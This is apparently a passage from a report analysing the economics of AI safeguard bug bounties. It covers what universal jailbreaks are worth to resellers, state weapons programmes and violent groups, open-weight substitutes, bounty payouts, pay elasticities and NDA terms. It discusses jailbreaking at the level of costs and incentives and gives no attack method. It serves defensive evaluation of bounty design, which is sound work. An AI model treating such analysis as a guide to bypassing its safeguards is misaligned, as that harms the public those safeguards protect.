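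Some attackers need a bypass to last longer than others do. A spy who loses access to a phone learns nothing more from it, and a reseller whose bypass stops working has to refund customers or find another one. An attacker who only wants answers to a list of questions, such as a weapons programme, might finish in two days and would keep the answers even if the bypass were fixed on the third. Quick fixes therefore reduce the payoff much more for resellers than for a weapons programme, unless the programme keeps running into new questions.

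### What a state might save

Another way to value a bypass is by the time it saves. If a programme costs *Y* dollars a year and the bypass shortens it by *k* months, the saving is:

Y × k/12

Three months of a programme that costs $10 million a year would be worth $2.5 million, which is 50 times OpenAI's top reward of $50,000 and 71 times Anthropic's. The duration and budget are illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact budget. A $10 million programme spends $50,000 in less than two days, and even a programme with only $200,000 a year would spend that much in three months.

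Judging by the known sums in the exploit trade, $10 million a year seems plausible for a state hacking programme. Crowdfense announced a $30 million budget for buying exploits. Apple says mercenary spyware attacks, which it associates with state actors, cost millions of dollars to develop. When the FBI confronted Williams, he estimated that the loss of at least two of the tools had cost his employer about $35 million. None of these figures is for a biological weapons programme, which could cost far more or far less.

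The three months are harder to defend. A chatbot can answer questions quickly, but it can't make an experiment finish sooner or get equipment through customs. If questions that a model could help with take up 10% of a two-year programme, and the bypass halves that time, it saves 1.2 months, or $1 million. If it saves only a week, it is worth about $190,000.

A state can also do more without a bypass than most attackers can, because it can employ experts, who need a model's help less. A larger budget therefore doesn't always mean a larger payoff. A bypass might save a well-staffed laboratory almost no time but save months for a state that is starting from scratch.

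Counting only salaries and running costs could also underestimate the payoff. A government at war might pay far more than $2.5 million to have a weapon three months earlier. Saving time can also be worth more than these costs in hacking, because an exploit may be ready too late for the negotiation or battle it was meant for.

A state might pay much less for a bypass than it would gain from it, because it may be able to find one itself, as Davies's team did for the British government. If finding one cost $20,000, the state would have no reason to pay a broker much more than that, even if the bypass saved it $2.5 million. The lack of a visible market in biology bypasses is therefore not good evidence that states wouldn't benefit from them.

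### Groups that want harm for its own sake

The value of a bypass to people who want to cause mass death is hard to express in dollars. Their payoff is the extra chance of success, which they may value above any sum a company could offer. A higher reward can therefore help only by making it more likely that someone else finds and reports the bypass first.

What limits such a group is usually what it can spend, as with the novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, who has less than $30,000. A more useful test for this kind of attacker is therefore whether the cost to break is less than both the payoff and the attacker's budget:

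C < min(V, W)

Here *W* is the most the attacker can spend. If that is $30,000, it makes no difference whether *V* is $1 million or $1 billion. An unclaimed reward can be fairly strong evidence about such an attacker, as it was about the attackers with small payoffs in the earlier calculations.

But *W* has to include unpaid time. A search that takes 500 hours would cost $50,000 if the group hired someone at $100 an hour, but almost nothing in cash if a member did it in the evenings. Few such groups are likely to include a skilled jailbreaker, but one that did could do work it couldn't afford to hire someone for.

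Some groups also have more money than the novice in the safety case. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, owned businesses, and its members included trained scientists. The calculation for a small state programme probably fits a group like that better.

### When another model will do

All of these payoffs shrink if the attacker can get similar help elsewhere. The main alternatives are other companies' models and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Someone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards, and no company sees the questions they ask.

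Attackers have plenty of these models to choose from. Lin and colleagues used the links between models and their training data to identify 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. People had downloaded 25 of the models more than a million times each, though most of those downloads may have been harmless. Experienced users on underground forums were giving newcomers instructions and tools for building cheap alternatives to FraudGPT.

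A rival company's weaker safeguards can also make a bypass less valuable. Grok 4.5 is one of the models that FAR.AI's testers broke cheaply. If it is good enough for an attacker's purpose, a bypass for Claude Fable 5 is worth very little extra to that attacker.

A phone exploit has no close substitute because the target chooses the phone. A spy who wants messages from one person's iPhone gains nothing from an exploit for somebody else's Android. Someone with a question, however, can take it to any model capable of answering it, which is a serious objection to the large multiples in the exploit table.

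Substitutes could remove the incentive gap for a reseller. If free models halved both the number of customers and the price in the earlier example, the expected takings would fall from $160,000 to $40,000. That is less than a posted reward of $50,000, so a reseller who was eligible for it and sure of being paid would earn more by reporting the bypass.

For the $10 million state programme, a substitute would have to match the bypass much more closely to bring the payoff down to OpenAI's top reward of $50,000. Suppose the bypass saves three months and an open-weight model saves two. The payoff falls from $2.5 million to about $830,000, which is still almost 17 times the reward. It falls to $50,000 only if the open-weight model saves all but about two days of the three months.

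Criminals' behaviour also suggests that free models are an imperfect substitute for jailbroken commercial ones. Rapid7 reports that FraudGPT's sellers moved from standalone models to jailbroken commercial ones, and Okta attributes the market in illicit accounts partly to demand for the most capable models. If free models were just as good, sellers would have less reason to use stolen accounts and bypasses that might stop working. Convenience may explain some of this, since running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware, but that expense also makes open-weight models a less attractive alternative.

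How quickly open-weight models catch up therefore matters a great deal. If they reach a closed model's level after *L* months, an attacker who is willing to wait that long can get the same help without a bypass. The bypass can't save more than *L* months, which caps its value to a programme at:

Y × L/12

The cap for the $10 million programme is about $830,000 if the lag is one month and $5 million if it is six. At six months, the cap is well above the $2.5 million estimate, so being able to wait wouldn't reduce the payoff at all. The lag also has to be measured in the attacker's subject, because an open-weight model that matches the leading models on general tests may still be weaker at biology if its developer left dangerous material out of the training data.

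The payoff from bypassing each new closed model's safeguards is probably highest in the first weeks after release, before open-weight developers have caught up. In those weeks, outsiders have also had the least time to test the safeguards.

A substitute that is almost as good may still be useless to an amateur. In the earlier ten-step example, the amateur needed a full answer at every step. An open-weight model that got only one step wrong would leave them stuck, so a bypass of a better model would be worth as much to them as if the open-weight model didn't exist. An expert who could fill in the missing step would barely need the bypass. The effect of substitutes on payoff therefore depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the models' average quality.

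An attacker has little reason to break this model if another one offers the same help. A payoff that is small for this reason shouldn't reassure the public much, even if it reassures the company. If other companies strengthen their safeguards, the payoff from bypassing this model rises even though the model hasn't changed. A reward that was competitive while Grok 4.5 was easy to break might be much too small once that weakness was fixed.

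## What taking part costs a skilled researcher, and whether higher pay changes it

In a 1998 piece on cracking contests, Schneier valued a competent cryptanalyst's time at a conservative $125 an hour. At that rate, a $10,000 prize paid for 80 hours, or two weeks, which he thought too little even to dig through the code. He said $100,000 might be worth a look, and $1 million would start to be interesting. That last sum is about four years' pay at his rate, which may seem a high threshold because these hourly figures are based on the analyst being certain to win the prize and collect it.

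The entry condition from the discussion of Schechter's bounds allows for the risk that she won't. Leaving out credit and the cost of joining, a search is worthwhile if it takes fewer hours than:

pqR/w

Suppose a company offers $25,000. A specialist gives herself a 30% chance of finding a qualifying bypass and, if she does, a 50% chance of being first and getting paid. Her expected winnings are $3,750. If she could earn $150 an hour elsewhere and gains nothing else from the bounty, she can justify spending 25 hours on it. If the reward doubles to $50,000, she can justify 50 hours.

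An attacker with a payoff of $1 million and the same 30% chance of success doesn't have to be first or convince a judge. The expected gain is $300,000, which justifies 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. All these inputs are illustrative, and the hourly rate matters a lot:

| Value of an hour | $25,000 bounty | $50,000 bounty | Attacker with a $1 million payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 125 hours | 250 hours | 10,000 hours |
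| $75 | 50 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| $150 | 25 hours | 50 hours | 2,000 hours |
| $250 | 15 hours | 30 hours | 1,200 hours |

The bottom row is roughly Schneier's $125 adjusted for inflation. The top rows may describe more of the people who actually enter bounties. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 159 people who look for software bugs, 64 of them living in South Asia and only 22 in North America. A reward that looks poor to an engineer in San Francisco can be good elsewhere, although someone with rare skills can often work remotely at San Francisco rates.

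The table uses the same 30% chance of success however long someone searches, which can't be right for somebody who puts in 2,000 hours. The average time needed to find a bypass is a more realistic measure. A 30% chance in 25 hours works out at one bypass every 83 hours. At $150 an hour, the $25,000 bounty is worth pursuing only if a bypass takes less than 83 hours on average. The threshold is 167 hours for the $50,000 bounty and about 6,700 hours for the attacker.

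Four of the universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's later rounds took a reported average of 27 hours each, well within the 83-hour limit, and one took 100 hours, just over it. But these figures cover only people who succeeded. If, for every person who succeeded in 27 hours, three others had searched for just as long and found nothing, the average would be 108 hours per jailbreak. That is over the limit, so a specialist who knew the odds would have stayed away.

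### What past entrants earned for their time

Anthropic estimated that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on its 2024 test, or about 16 hours each over two months. If one of them had won the full $15,000 and nobody had earned anything else, the group would have averaged about $5 an hour. Using the central estimate of 4,720 hours from Sharma and colleagues, the averages would be about 26 hours each and $3 an hour.

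The actual payments were higher than that because Anthropic paid about $92,000 for partial successes, which comes to roughly $20 an hour on the central estimate. The public challenge of February 2025 paid about $15 an hour across the 3,700 hours people spent on it. It would have paid about $8 an hour if Anthropic had paid only the two prizes it advertised.

An average like this includes many people who never had much chance, so the best entrants could reasonably expect more, but the prize money limits how many of them could. At $150 an hour, the $55,000 that Anthropic paid out in February would have covered 367 hours, about a tenth of the total. The people who worked the other nine-tenths must have valued their time at less, overestimated their chances, or had reasons other than money.

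The average of 16 hours also limits what a claim of thousands of hours of testing can show. If 183 people each spend 16 hours, they can try a great many ideas between them, but few would get far with one that takes 200 hours to develop. Some participants surely spent much longer than others, but the total could be large even if nobody attempted a long search. Someone who did the calculation above and was a little pessimistic would stop at about 16 hours.

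### Paying only the first finder

Rivals lower a searcher's expected pay when only the first finder gets the full reward, as in OpenAI's $25,000 rounds. If *n* equally able people enter and each has an independent chance *p* of finding one, each can expect to earn:

R × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/n

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and they share that chance equally. For a $25,000 reward:

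| Entrants | Expected pay if each has a 30% chance | Expected pay if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,500 | $250 |
| 2 | $6,375 | $249 |
| 5 | $4,160 | $245 |
| 10 | $2,429 | $239 |
| 50 | $500 | $198 |

If each entrant has a 30% chance of succeeding, the specialist at $150 an hour can justify spending 50 hours if she is alone, 16 if there are ten entrants, and about three if there are fifty. The opening example's 50% chance of being first and paid corresponds to roughly six entrants, if the company never disputes a claim.

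When each person has only a 1% chance of finding a bypass, competition matters little. Fifty entrants reduce each one's expected pay by about a fifth, because it's unlikely that anyone else will find a bypass either. Competition therefore discourages people most when a bypass is so easy to find that somebody would probably have claimed the reward anyway. When a bypass is hard to find, the main deterrent is the prospect of finding nothing. But entrants don't know in advance how hard the search will be, and if they share methods, each is more likely to be beaten than the formula implies.

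Slow repairs make the problem worse. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, point out that other people can still find a flaw until the company fixes it, and only the first finder is paid. In their data on software bounties run through HackerOne, the median time to resolve a report was 52 days. Even in Anthropic's continuing programme, which rewards each new universal jailbreak, two people who find the same one can't both expect the full sum.

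Uncertain pay also deters some researchers. In interviews with 24 bug hunters, Akgul and colleagues found that nine worried about whether and when they would get paid. Four kept a full-time job for the stable income, and five said the uncertainty stopped them from hunting bugs full time. One of them thought they could earn "over 150 grand" but said the money would arrive too irregularly to live on without savings. For people who need a steady income, the break-even hours above are too high.

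### Spreading effort across programmes

A bug hunter can reduce this risk by working on many bounties. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied payments in 35 public HackerOne programmes and found that the money encourages hunters to do this.

They multiplied the total reward for finding *k* bugs by how often researchers get that far. Within a single programme, the total reward grew as k^1.40 but the frequency fell as k^−1.85, so the product shrinks as k^−0.45 and by the tenth bug is about a third of what it was for the first. Across all programmes together, the reward grew as k^1.24 and the frequency fell as k^−1.05, so the product grows as k^0.19 and by the tenth bug is about one and a half times its starting value.

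Maillart and colleagues explain this by differences in skill and outlook. Each researcher can see certain bugs that others miss, but after finding those in one product, she does better by taking the same skills to another. A company should therefore gain more from recruiting new researchers than from keeping existing ones. In their data, a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs, though this may be partly because products with more bugs attract more researchers.

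People who want to break AI safeguards have far fewer bounties to spread their effort across than ordinary bug hunters do. Someone with a 15% chance of payment in each programme has an 80% chance of earning something from ten programmes, but only a 28% chance from two. A specialist in universal jailbreaks is therefore much more likely to earn nothing after a lot of work, even if the expected pay per hour is the same.

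New programmes may also take researchers away from existing ones. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest model, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each older programme. Sridhar and Ng objected that cause and effect might be reversed, since companies could be joining because the existing programmes were busy. In a larger dataset that included private programmes, they found no significant effect. The thesis version of their study, *Hacking for Good*, had reported that new programmes reduce reports to old ones, so the result seems to depend on the method of analysis.

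Any such effect would matter more in a small field. When OpenAI doubled its top reward to $50,000, it may have drawn some people away from testing Anthropic's safeguards. That would have made an unclaimed reward at OpenAI slightly more informative and one at Anthropic slightly less so.

### Google's pay rise of July 2024

The best evidence on whether higher pay brings better reports is Wang and colleagues' study of Google's software bounties. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010, after keeping its rewards largely unchanged since 2013. It did not change rewards for the least important products. The researchers could therefore look for a change at a known date and compare different kinds of bug.

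The analysis covered 957 bugs reported by 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024. The comparison group was 367 bugs from 199 people in two Google programmes whose reward tables had not changed. The analysis excluded bugs from special events and grants. Some of those events and grants drew top researchers away from the main programme after rewards rose, so excluding these bugs probably made the effect look smaller.

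Their main measure was the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the pay doubles the number of bugs.

| Kind of bug | Change in bugs per month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | +12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Top tier (in the most sensitive products) | About +3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
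| High merit (exceptionally good reports) | +4.2 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| High or critical severity | +5.6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| All bugs in the comparison programmes | +1.6 | 0.14 | −0.70 to 1.80 |

The total rose from about 35 bugs a month to 48, a weak response given that the average payment nearly tripled. Top-tier bugs increased far more, from one every three months to more than three a month. These rates amount to only six bugs in the 18 months before the pay rise and twenty in the six months after it, which is why the interval for the elasticity is so wide, though even its lower end is above 2.

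The average payment for a top-tier bug rose 124%, from $7,417 to $16,626, while the posted maximum rose 222%. These figures show how far a posted maximum can be from what a typical successful researcher receives. They don't measure a researcher's chance of being paid, because the maximum applies only to the worst kinds of flaw.

A small group of new and very productive researchers accounted for much of the increase in bugs found. The number of people submitting a first report each month barely changed, and most of them never found a valid bug. Established researchers found more top-tier and high-merit bugs than before, even though their total output fell. Google's higher pay seems to have reached the people a company running a hard bounty would want, which is better evidence of its effect than a larger number of participants would have been.

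### How far to trust the Google result

A difficult bug can take months to find, so reports may not jump as soon as the reward does. Besides comparing averages, Wang and colleagues therefore tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and for a change in the trend. Both results were statistically significant for top-tier bugs and narrowly missed the usual threshold for all bugs together. For high-severity bugs, neither was close to significant.

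Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products that October, with similar rewards, and the publicity may have attracted people. When the researchers removed all cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in top-tier and high-merit bugs remained. They also note that the number of bugs to find changes as Google updates its software, and that offers from other companies or exploit brokers could have affected where people worked. They knew of no major change in rewards at Google's main competitors during the period.

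The average payment in the comparison programmes rose by 76% although their reward tables stayed the same, presumably because people reported a different mix of bugs. The average payment in the main programme must also depend partly on the mix, so an elasticity calculated from that average doesn't isolate the response to Google's decision.

The largest figure probably doesn't apply to an AI company. Google sets its tiers by how sensitive a product is, not how hard it is to attack. Researchers who had been testing ordinary products could switch to sensitive ones in response to the new rewards, and the share of bugs in ordinary products did fall by 15 percentage points. An AI company that doubles its reward for a universal biology jailbreak may not have researchers already working on its other products who could switch in the same way.

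Severity describes the attack itself, so it more closely matches the difference between a narrow bypass and a universal one, but its elasticity was only 0.26. High merit is in between because it reflects the quality of the whole report. None of the three measures difficulty, and nobody has run a similar study on safeguard bounties.

The effect may also fade. Total bug counts kept growing in 2025, but top-tier and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers had already found many of them by the end of 2024, leaving harder ones. If the same happens with bypasses, a higher reward might produce several quick claims and then a period without any, which would be stronger evidence than the period without claims before the rise.

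### Why pay seems to matter less on HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied more than 50,000 valid reports to private and public programmes on HackerOne from August 2014 to January 2020. For the median programme, they estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size was between 0.1 and 0.2. That programme received four valid reports a month, so doubling its average bounty would bring in roughly half a report more each month.

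The two studies agree much more than this suggests. Google's elasticity for all bugs was 0.21, almost the same as the upper end of the HackerOne range. Wang and colleagues found strong responses only when they separated the most valuable bugs from the rest. Sridhar and Ng had no data on severity, so they counted a trivial flaw and a disastrous one as one report each, and they say this probably made them underestimate the elasticity. The bounties in their data were also small, with a median of about $367, so most of their evidence concerns bugs that nobody would spend weeks on.

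Their estimate may also be low because they adjusted statistically for reverse causation in the number of new programmes and the time taken to resolve reports, but not in the size of the bounty. A company whose product has few bugs left may raise its bounty to keep researchers interested. If many companies do this, high bounties will go with few reports, and pay will seem to matter less than it does.

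Sridhar and Ng conclude from the low figure that money is not the main motive for most hackers. Wang and colleagues explain the weak response for ordinary bugs differently, saying that researchers were already finding nearly all the easy ones. If they are right, paying more would turn up few additional bugs even if money were most hackers' main motive.

HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners, who want exposure, are the least sensitive to pay, and that the best hackers are more sensitive because they have other opportunities. This fits Google's experience. The best hackers' sensitivity to pay matters more than the average, since the top 7% of hackers account for nearly 40% of valid reports. Google pays some established researchers a retainer for taking part regularly, with bonuses for results, and one leading hacker said he found this attractive. HackerOne's chief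 executive, Mårten Mickos, was less worried that rich companies would take all the talent. He noted that it takes at least two or three years to earn a strong reputation, so other companies can use hackers who are still building theirs.

Financial companies received about 2.3 fewer reports a month than companies in other sectors, and retailers about 1.4 fewer, though Sridhar and Ng describe these estimates as not significant at the usual 5% level. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, has suggested that some hackers keep back flaws that are easy to turn into money, and a way into a bank is easier to sell than a way into a social network. However, banks may simply have better security. The result is weak evidence that people report fewer flaws when there is a gap between the reward for reporting and an attacker's payoff, but it does come from real behaviour.

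### From pay to the miss rate

An elasticity can be turned into a rough change in the miss rate. If qualifying reports arrive at random and independently, and a company raises its pay by a fraction *g*, then:

new miss rate = m^(1 + ηg)

Here *m* is the old miss rate and *η* is the elasticity. Suppose a company doubles its pay, so *g* is 1, and *m* is 0.5.

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | New miss rate |
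|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | HackerOne, or all Google bugs | 0.44 |
| 0.26 | Google, high severity | 0.42 |
| 2.16 | Google, high merit | 0.11 |
| 7.24 | Google, top tier | 0.003 |

If bypasses follow the pattern in the first two rows, doubling the reward hardly improves the search, and an unclaimed reward is then more informative mainly because it covers more expensive bypasses. If they follow the third row, doubling the reward both improves the search and makes an unclaimed reward more informative.

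If the doubling brings the effective reward to $100,000 and nobody claims it, the chance that the earlier attacker with a $1 million payoff can afford a bypass falls from 75% before the bounty to about 65% with an elasticity of 0.2, or 55% with an elasticity of 2.16. These figures assume the same miss rate for easy and hard bypasses, which makes the larger reward look better than it is.

The last row is not believable for a universal jailbreak, because it would mean that doubling the pay makes people find almost everything. An elasticity estimated from twenty-six bugs can't support that conclusion.

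### Working for something other than money

Money came first when Akgul and colleagues had 159 bug hunters rate the benefits of bounties, but not by much. They combined the answers into a score for each benefit, which gives the probability that a participant would rate one benefit above another:

score of the first / (score of the first + score of the second)

Money scored 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140 and reputation 0.048. A typical participant would therefore rank money above learning only 53% of the time, above enjoyment 58% and above reputation 80%. The low rating for reputation surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had suggested it might matter as much as money.

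Eight of their 24 interviewees said they had more important motives than money. One sometimes looked for programmes that pay nothing, because bugs are easier to find there. When choosing between programmes, people cared more about the range of products they could test than about the reward. This puts jailbreak bounties at a disadvantage, because they usually cover one model and a short list of questions.

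The survey reached only people who already take part in bounties, a bias that Akgul and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore missed anyone who looked at the pay and decided to do something else, and those may be the people a company most needs to hear from. More than half of the participants spent less than ten hours a week on bounties, and most of those who reported their bounty income earned less than $30,000 a year from it.

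Credit comes only with success, so it belongs in the effective reward along with the money. Enjoyment and learning come with every hour of work, even if the searcher finds nothing, so they reduce the cost of that hour. If the specialist in the opening example would pay $100 an hour for the fun and the practice, her time costs her $50 an hour instead of $150, and the $25,000 bounty justifies 75 hours instead of 25. Without the fun and practice, the reward would have to triple to justify 75 hours. This partly explains why people worked for $20 an hour or less in Anthropic's tests.

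Enthusiasm is hard to direct, though. RSA's contests benefited from it, but Schneier said no prize would make the best cryptanalysts study an obscure company's product when they could look for flaws in Windows or mobile phones. The leading AI models are neither obscure nor dull, so this part of his objection applies less to Anthropic or OpenAI. But he also found reverse-engineering tedious, and the later stages of a long search may be tedious too. Someone who enjoys the first 20 hours may want full pay for the next 200, and an NDA removes some of the benefits other than pay.

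Schneier's own company ran a contest that spared entrants much of the financial risk. It offered $10,000, no more than the prizes he had called too small, for the best criticism of its Twofish cipher, regardless of how successful the attack was. An entrant could still lose to a better paper, but someone was sure to win, and entrants could publish their work either way.

### AI tools and the cost of searching

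Companies can also encourage searching by making it easier. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* summarises work with researchers from MIT and Harvard on the market for undisclosed software flaws. They concluded that price is only one of several ways to influence the market, and that rewarding people for tools and techniques is a more efficient way for defenders to reduce attackers' stock of flaws. A tool that finds a hundred flaws is worth more to a defender than a report of one. HackerOne sells bounty services, but this conclusion doesn't particularly favour its main product.

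AI has since supplied such tools to everyone. Suppose one cuts the time needed for any search to a tenth. A bypass that used to take 500 hours was worth the time of an attacker with a payoff of $1 million, but not of the specialist chasing $25,000, whose limit was 83 hours. It now takes 50 hours, so the bounty can justify the specialist's search. A bypass that used to take 20,000 hours was beyond both limits. It now takes 2,000, which is within only the attacker's. The attacker's limit is still 80 times the specialist's, so even when both have the tool, some bypasses are worth only the attacker's time, though they are harder ones than before.

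The evidence so far is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that the number of new researchers in Google's programme grew in 2025, and say that AI tools may have made it easier to start. The growth could also have been a delayed effect of the higher rewards. Total bugs increased while the most valuable kinds tapered off. This could mean that the tools mostly helped with easier bugs, or that the best bugs were running out.

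Tools have also produced a lot of worthless reports. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 TechCrunch article about fake and low-quality submissions as one of their sources for the growth of AI in bug hunting. If reviewers must read more of these reports, genuine finders wait longer for an answer, and more people waste time on each flaw while it stays open.

A shift from labour to computing also changes who will search. FAR.AI estimates that an automated search costs more than $14,000 for the strongest models. A specialist with expected winnings of $3,750, or $7,500 from a $50,000 reward, would expect to lose money on one. An enthusiast may work unpaid in the evenings but is unlikely to spend $14,000. The attacker with an expected gain of $300,000 would still expect a large profit. Anthropic's free access for accepted testers removes part of this cost, but they may still have to pay for other models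 to generate and sort their attempts.

The outside experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system also used automated tools. If those tools become standard among bounty entrants, more people will find that kind of bypass at about the same time, and each entrant's chance of being first will fall. For a bypass that the tools can't find, someone will still have to decide that the reward justifies a long search by hand.

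## How confidentiality and entry terms affect who takes part

A specialist who thinks a long search is worth her time still has to be admitted to the bounty and accept its terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose whom to admit and require participants to sign an NDA. These conditions can deter people whom the money would otherwise attract, perhaps including some of the most capable searchers.

OpenAI put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under NDA for both the ChatGPT agent bounty of July 2025 and the GPT-5.5 bounty of April 2026. A completion is the model's reply, so the NDA covers failed attempts as well as a winning method. It also covers emails with the company. When OpenAI announced its continuing programme in July 2026, it said that testers would sign an NDA but did not say what the NDA would cover.

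Anthropic forbids testers from revealing the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models, or the names of other testers. A final clause bars them from disclosing nearly everything else about the programme.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Effect on the entry condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Prompts, replies, findings and communications (2025 and April 2026) | Nearly everything, including bypasses it has already fixed | Lowers *B* |
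| Entry | By application, or by invitation from a vetted list | By application | Raises *F* and excludes some people |
| Judging | Partial awards at OpenAI's discretion | Anthropic's sole criteria and discretion | Lowers *q* |
| Use of submissions | Not stated in the announcements | Anthropic may use, store, share or publish them indefinitely | Can make a searcher's private methods less valuable |

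### What an NDA costs a finder

The specialist in the earlier $25,000 example has a 30% chance of finding a qualifying bypass and a 50% chance of then being paid, so they could justify 25 hours of searching at $150 an hour.

Suppose she could also publish the bypass, and that doing so would bring her $10,000 in future work. Adding the $12,500 in expected prize money would make her effective reward $22,500, enough to justify 45 hours. If an NDA stopped her from publishing, she could justify only 25 hours.

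To make up for this, the company would have to raise the posted reward by:

B/q

To make up for the $10,000 she loses by not publishing, the company would have to raise the posted reward by $20,000, from $25,000 to $45,000, because she thinks she has only a 50% chance of collecting it. Losing the right to publish deters her as much as cutting the posted reward by $20,000, to $5,000. If she thought her chance of payment was only 25%, the company would have to add $40,000.

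The $10,000 is invented, and the true figure must vary a lot from person to person. A professional bug hunter who never publishes loses nothing by signing, while a doctoral student who needs papers to get a job might value publication more than the whole prize. Anthropic's testers keep a little credit, because they can tell an employer that the company selected them. But testers who find nothing can say the same, so this is a reason to join the programme, not much of a reason to search hard.

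An NDA that covers failures also makes the search less efficient. A tester who spends 50 hours on an idea that doesn't work can't warn others outside the programme, so several people may waste time on it. But secrecy stops rivals from copying a half-finished method, which gives its inventor a better chance of being first.

### Getting in

The application forms are short. For the ChatGPT agent bounty, OpenAI asked for a name, an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan, and gave people 12 days to apply. By July 2026 it was asking only for a name, affiliation and experience, with no fixed deadline.

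A few hours of paperwork can deter people from a bounty that is only just worth entering. Suppose the specialist expects to search for 20 hours, values her time at $150 an hour, and has expected winnings of $3,750. She then expects to gain $750. If the application form takes her an hour and she has an even chance of getting in, roughly the share of applicants Anthropic accepted in 2024, applying is worth $225 to her. If she would also have to spend five hours getting her employer's lawyers to approve the NDA once accepted, that would cancel out the $750 gain, and she would be better off not applying.

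With a $50,000 reward, the same five hours would hardly matter, because she would still expect to gain $3,750 after accounting for them. A company can therefore compensate people for paperwork quite easily by raising the reward, but a larger reward won't bring in anyone who isn't allowed to enter.

OpenAI requires an existing ChatGPT account, which could exclude someone who lost theirs for jailbreaking. Having to give a name and affiliation may deter people who want to stay anonymous. OpenAI also invites people from what it calls a vetted list of trusted biology red-teamers, who aren't necessarily the best at breaking its safeguards.

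The effect on the miss rate depends on who stays away. If qualifying reports arrive at random and independently, then:

new miss rate = m^f

Here *m* is the miss rate when everyone takes part, and *f* is the fraction of useful searching that remains. If *m* is 0.1 and the terms remove half of the useful searching, the miss rate rises to about 0.32. In the earlier worked example, if a reward with an effective value of $100,000 goes unclaimed, the chance that the $1 million attacker can afford a bypass is then 62% instead of 55%.

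If the terms instead turn away half the entrants, but those entrants would have done only 5% of the useful searching, the miss rate rises to 0.11 and the chance stays at about 55%.

Choosing who takes part can also improve the search. Anthropic explained in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it limited its May 2025 round to invited people so that it could give timely feedback on submissions. Someone who hears back within a day can try far more ideas in a month than someone who waits two weeks for each answer.

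### Who judges the reports and who keeps the data

Anthropic's sole discretion over payment makes *q* harder for an outsider to estimate. OpenAI sets a tighter condition for its top prize, which requires a prompt that clears every question, but it still has to decide whether a jailbreak is a "true" universal one. If the specialist came to believe a company would reject half the reports she had expected it to accept, *q* would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and she could justify only 12.5 hours, the same as if the posted reward had been halved.

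A company's discretion over payment can also help entrants. Anthropic used it in February 2025 to pay two people who had won neither advertised prize. A researcher who has seen a company act generously may estimate a higher *q* than the written terms justify.

An NDA may lower *q* as well as *B*. In an ordinary dispute, a finder can threaten to publish the rejected report and let other experts judge it. A tester whose NDA covers findings and communications can't do that without permission, so the company has less to lose from an unfair decision. The company may still decide fairly, but a cautious tester would allow for the possibility that it won't.

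The data clause matters most to people who already have private methods. Anthropic may use all of testers' submissions for safety research, model development and related purposes, with no further obligation to them. This includes what they submit to its products in connection with the programme, so it apparently covers failed prompts. A consultant who tries a valuable technique may therefore help Anthropic block it without earning anything.

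If *D* is the value she expects to lose in this way, the condition for entering becomes:

p(qR + B) > wh + F + D

If *D* is $2,000, the specialist's expected winnings of $3,750 leave $1,750 to pay for her time, so she can justify just under 12 hours instead of 25. To restore the full 25, the company would have to raise the posted reward by *D/pq*, or about $13,300. Offsetting a $2,000 loss of publication value would take an increase of only $4,000, because she loses that value only if she succeeds, whereas she gives up *D* whether or not she finds anything.

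Most entrants probably have no private method valuable enough to protect, and an attacker who uses one on a live product also risks exposing it. But the people with the best private methods are the most important entrants for a bounty to attract.

### The music industry's challenge

The clearest case of researchers refusing money because of its conditions comes from a digital music contest. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of more than 180 companies and organisations, invited the public to break six copy-control technologies. Four were watermarks, which are signals hidden in a recording and meant to be inaudible.

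A team led by Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten took part. SDMI's automatic checker confirmed that the team had beaten all four watermarks, according to *Felten v. RIAA* (2001), a legal complaint that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, later filed for the researchers. The researchers believed they had also beaten a fifth technology, but its checker was faulty. They did not attack the sixth because SDMI had given them too little information.

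SDMI offered $10,000 for each technology, split among everyone who found a different successful attack on it. SDMI had the final say on whether an attack succeeded. Anyone who took the money had to hand over the rights to the attack and promise to keep its details secret. One team turned the money down and wrote a paper instead.

The nine researchers gave up at most $50,000, or about $5,600 each, and less if other people had also succeeded. They evidently valued the freedom to publish more than that. This doesn't show how much other people value publication, but it makes the $10,000 in the calculation above look reasonable for an academic.

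SDMI's terms were more permissive than those of today's AI bounties in one important way. An entrant who succeeded could avoid the strictest secrecy terms by declining the prize and signing nothing further. Anthropic and OpenAI require an NDA at the start, so researchers who felt as Felten's team did about publishing would have to stay out, and the company wouldn't learn what they could have done.

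Anyone judging the technologies by SDMI's paid winners would also have been misled. SDMI offered to send people a list of those who had both submitted a successful attack and been paid. Felten's team would not have been on the list, even though it had beaten at least four of the six technologies.

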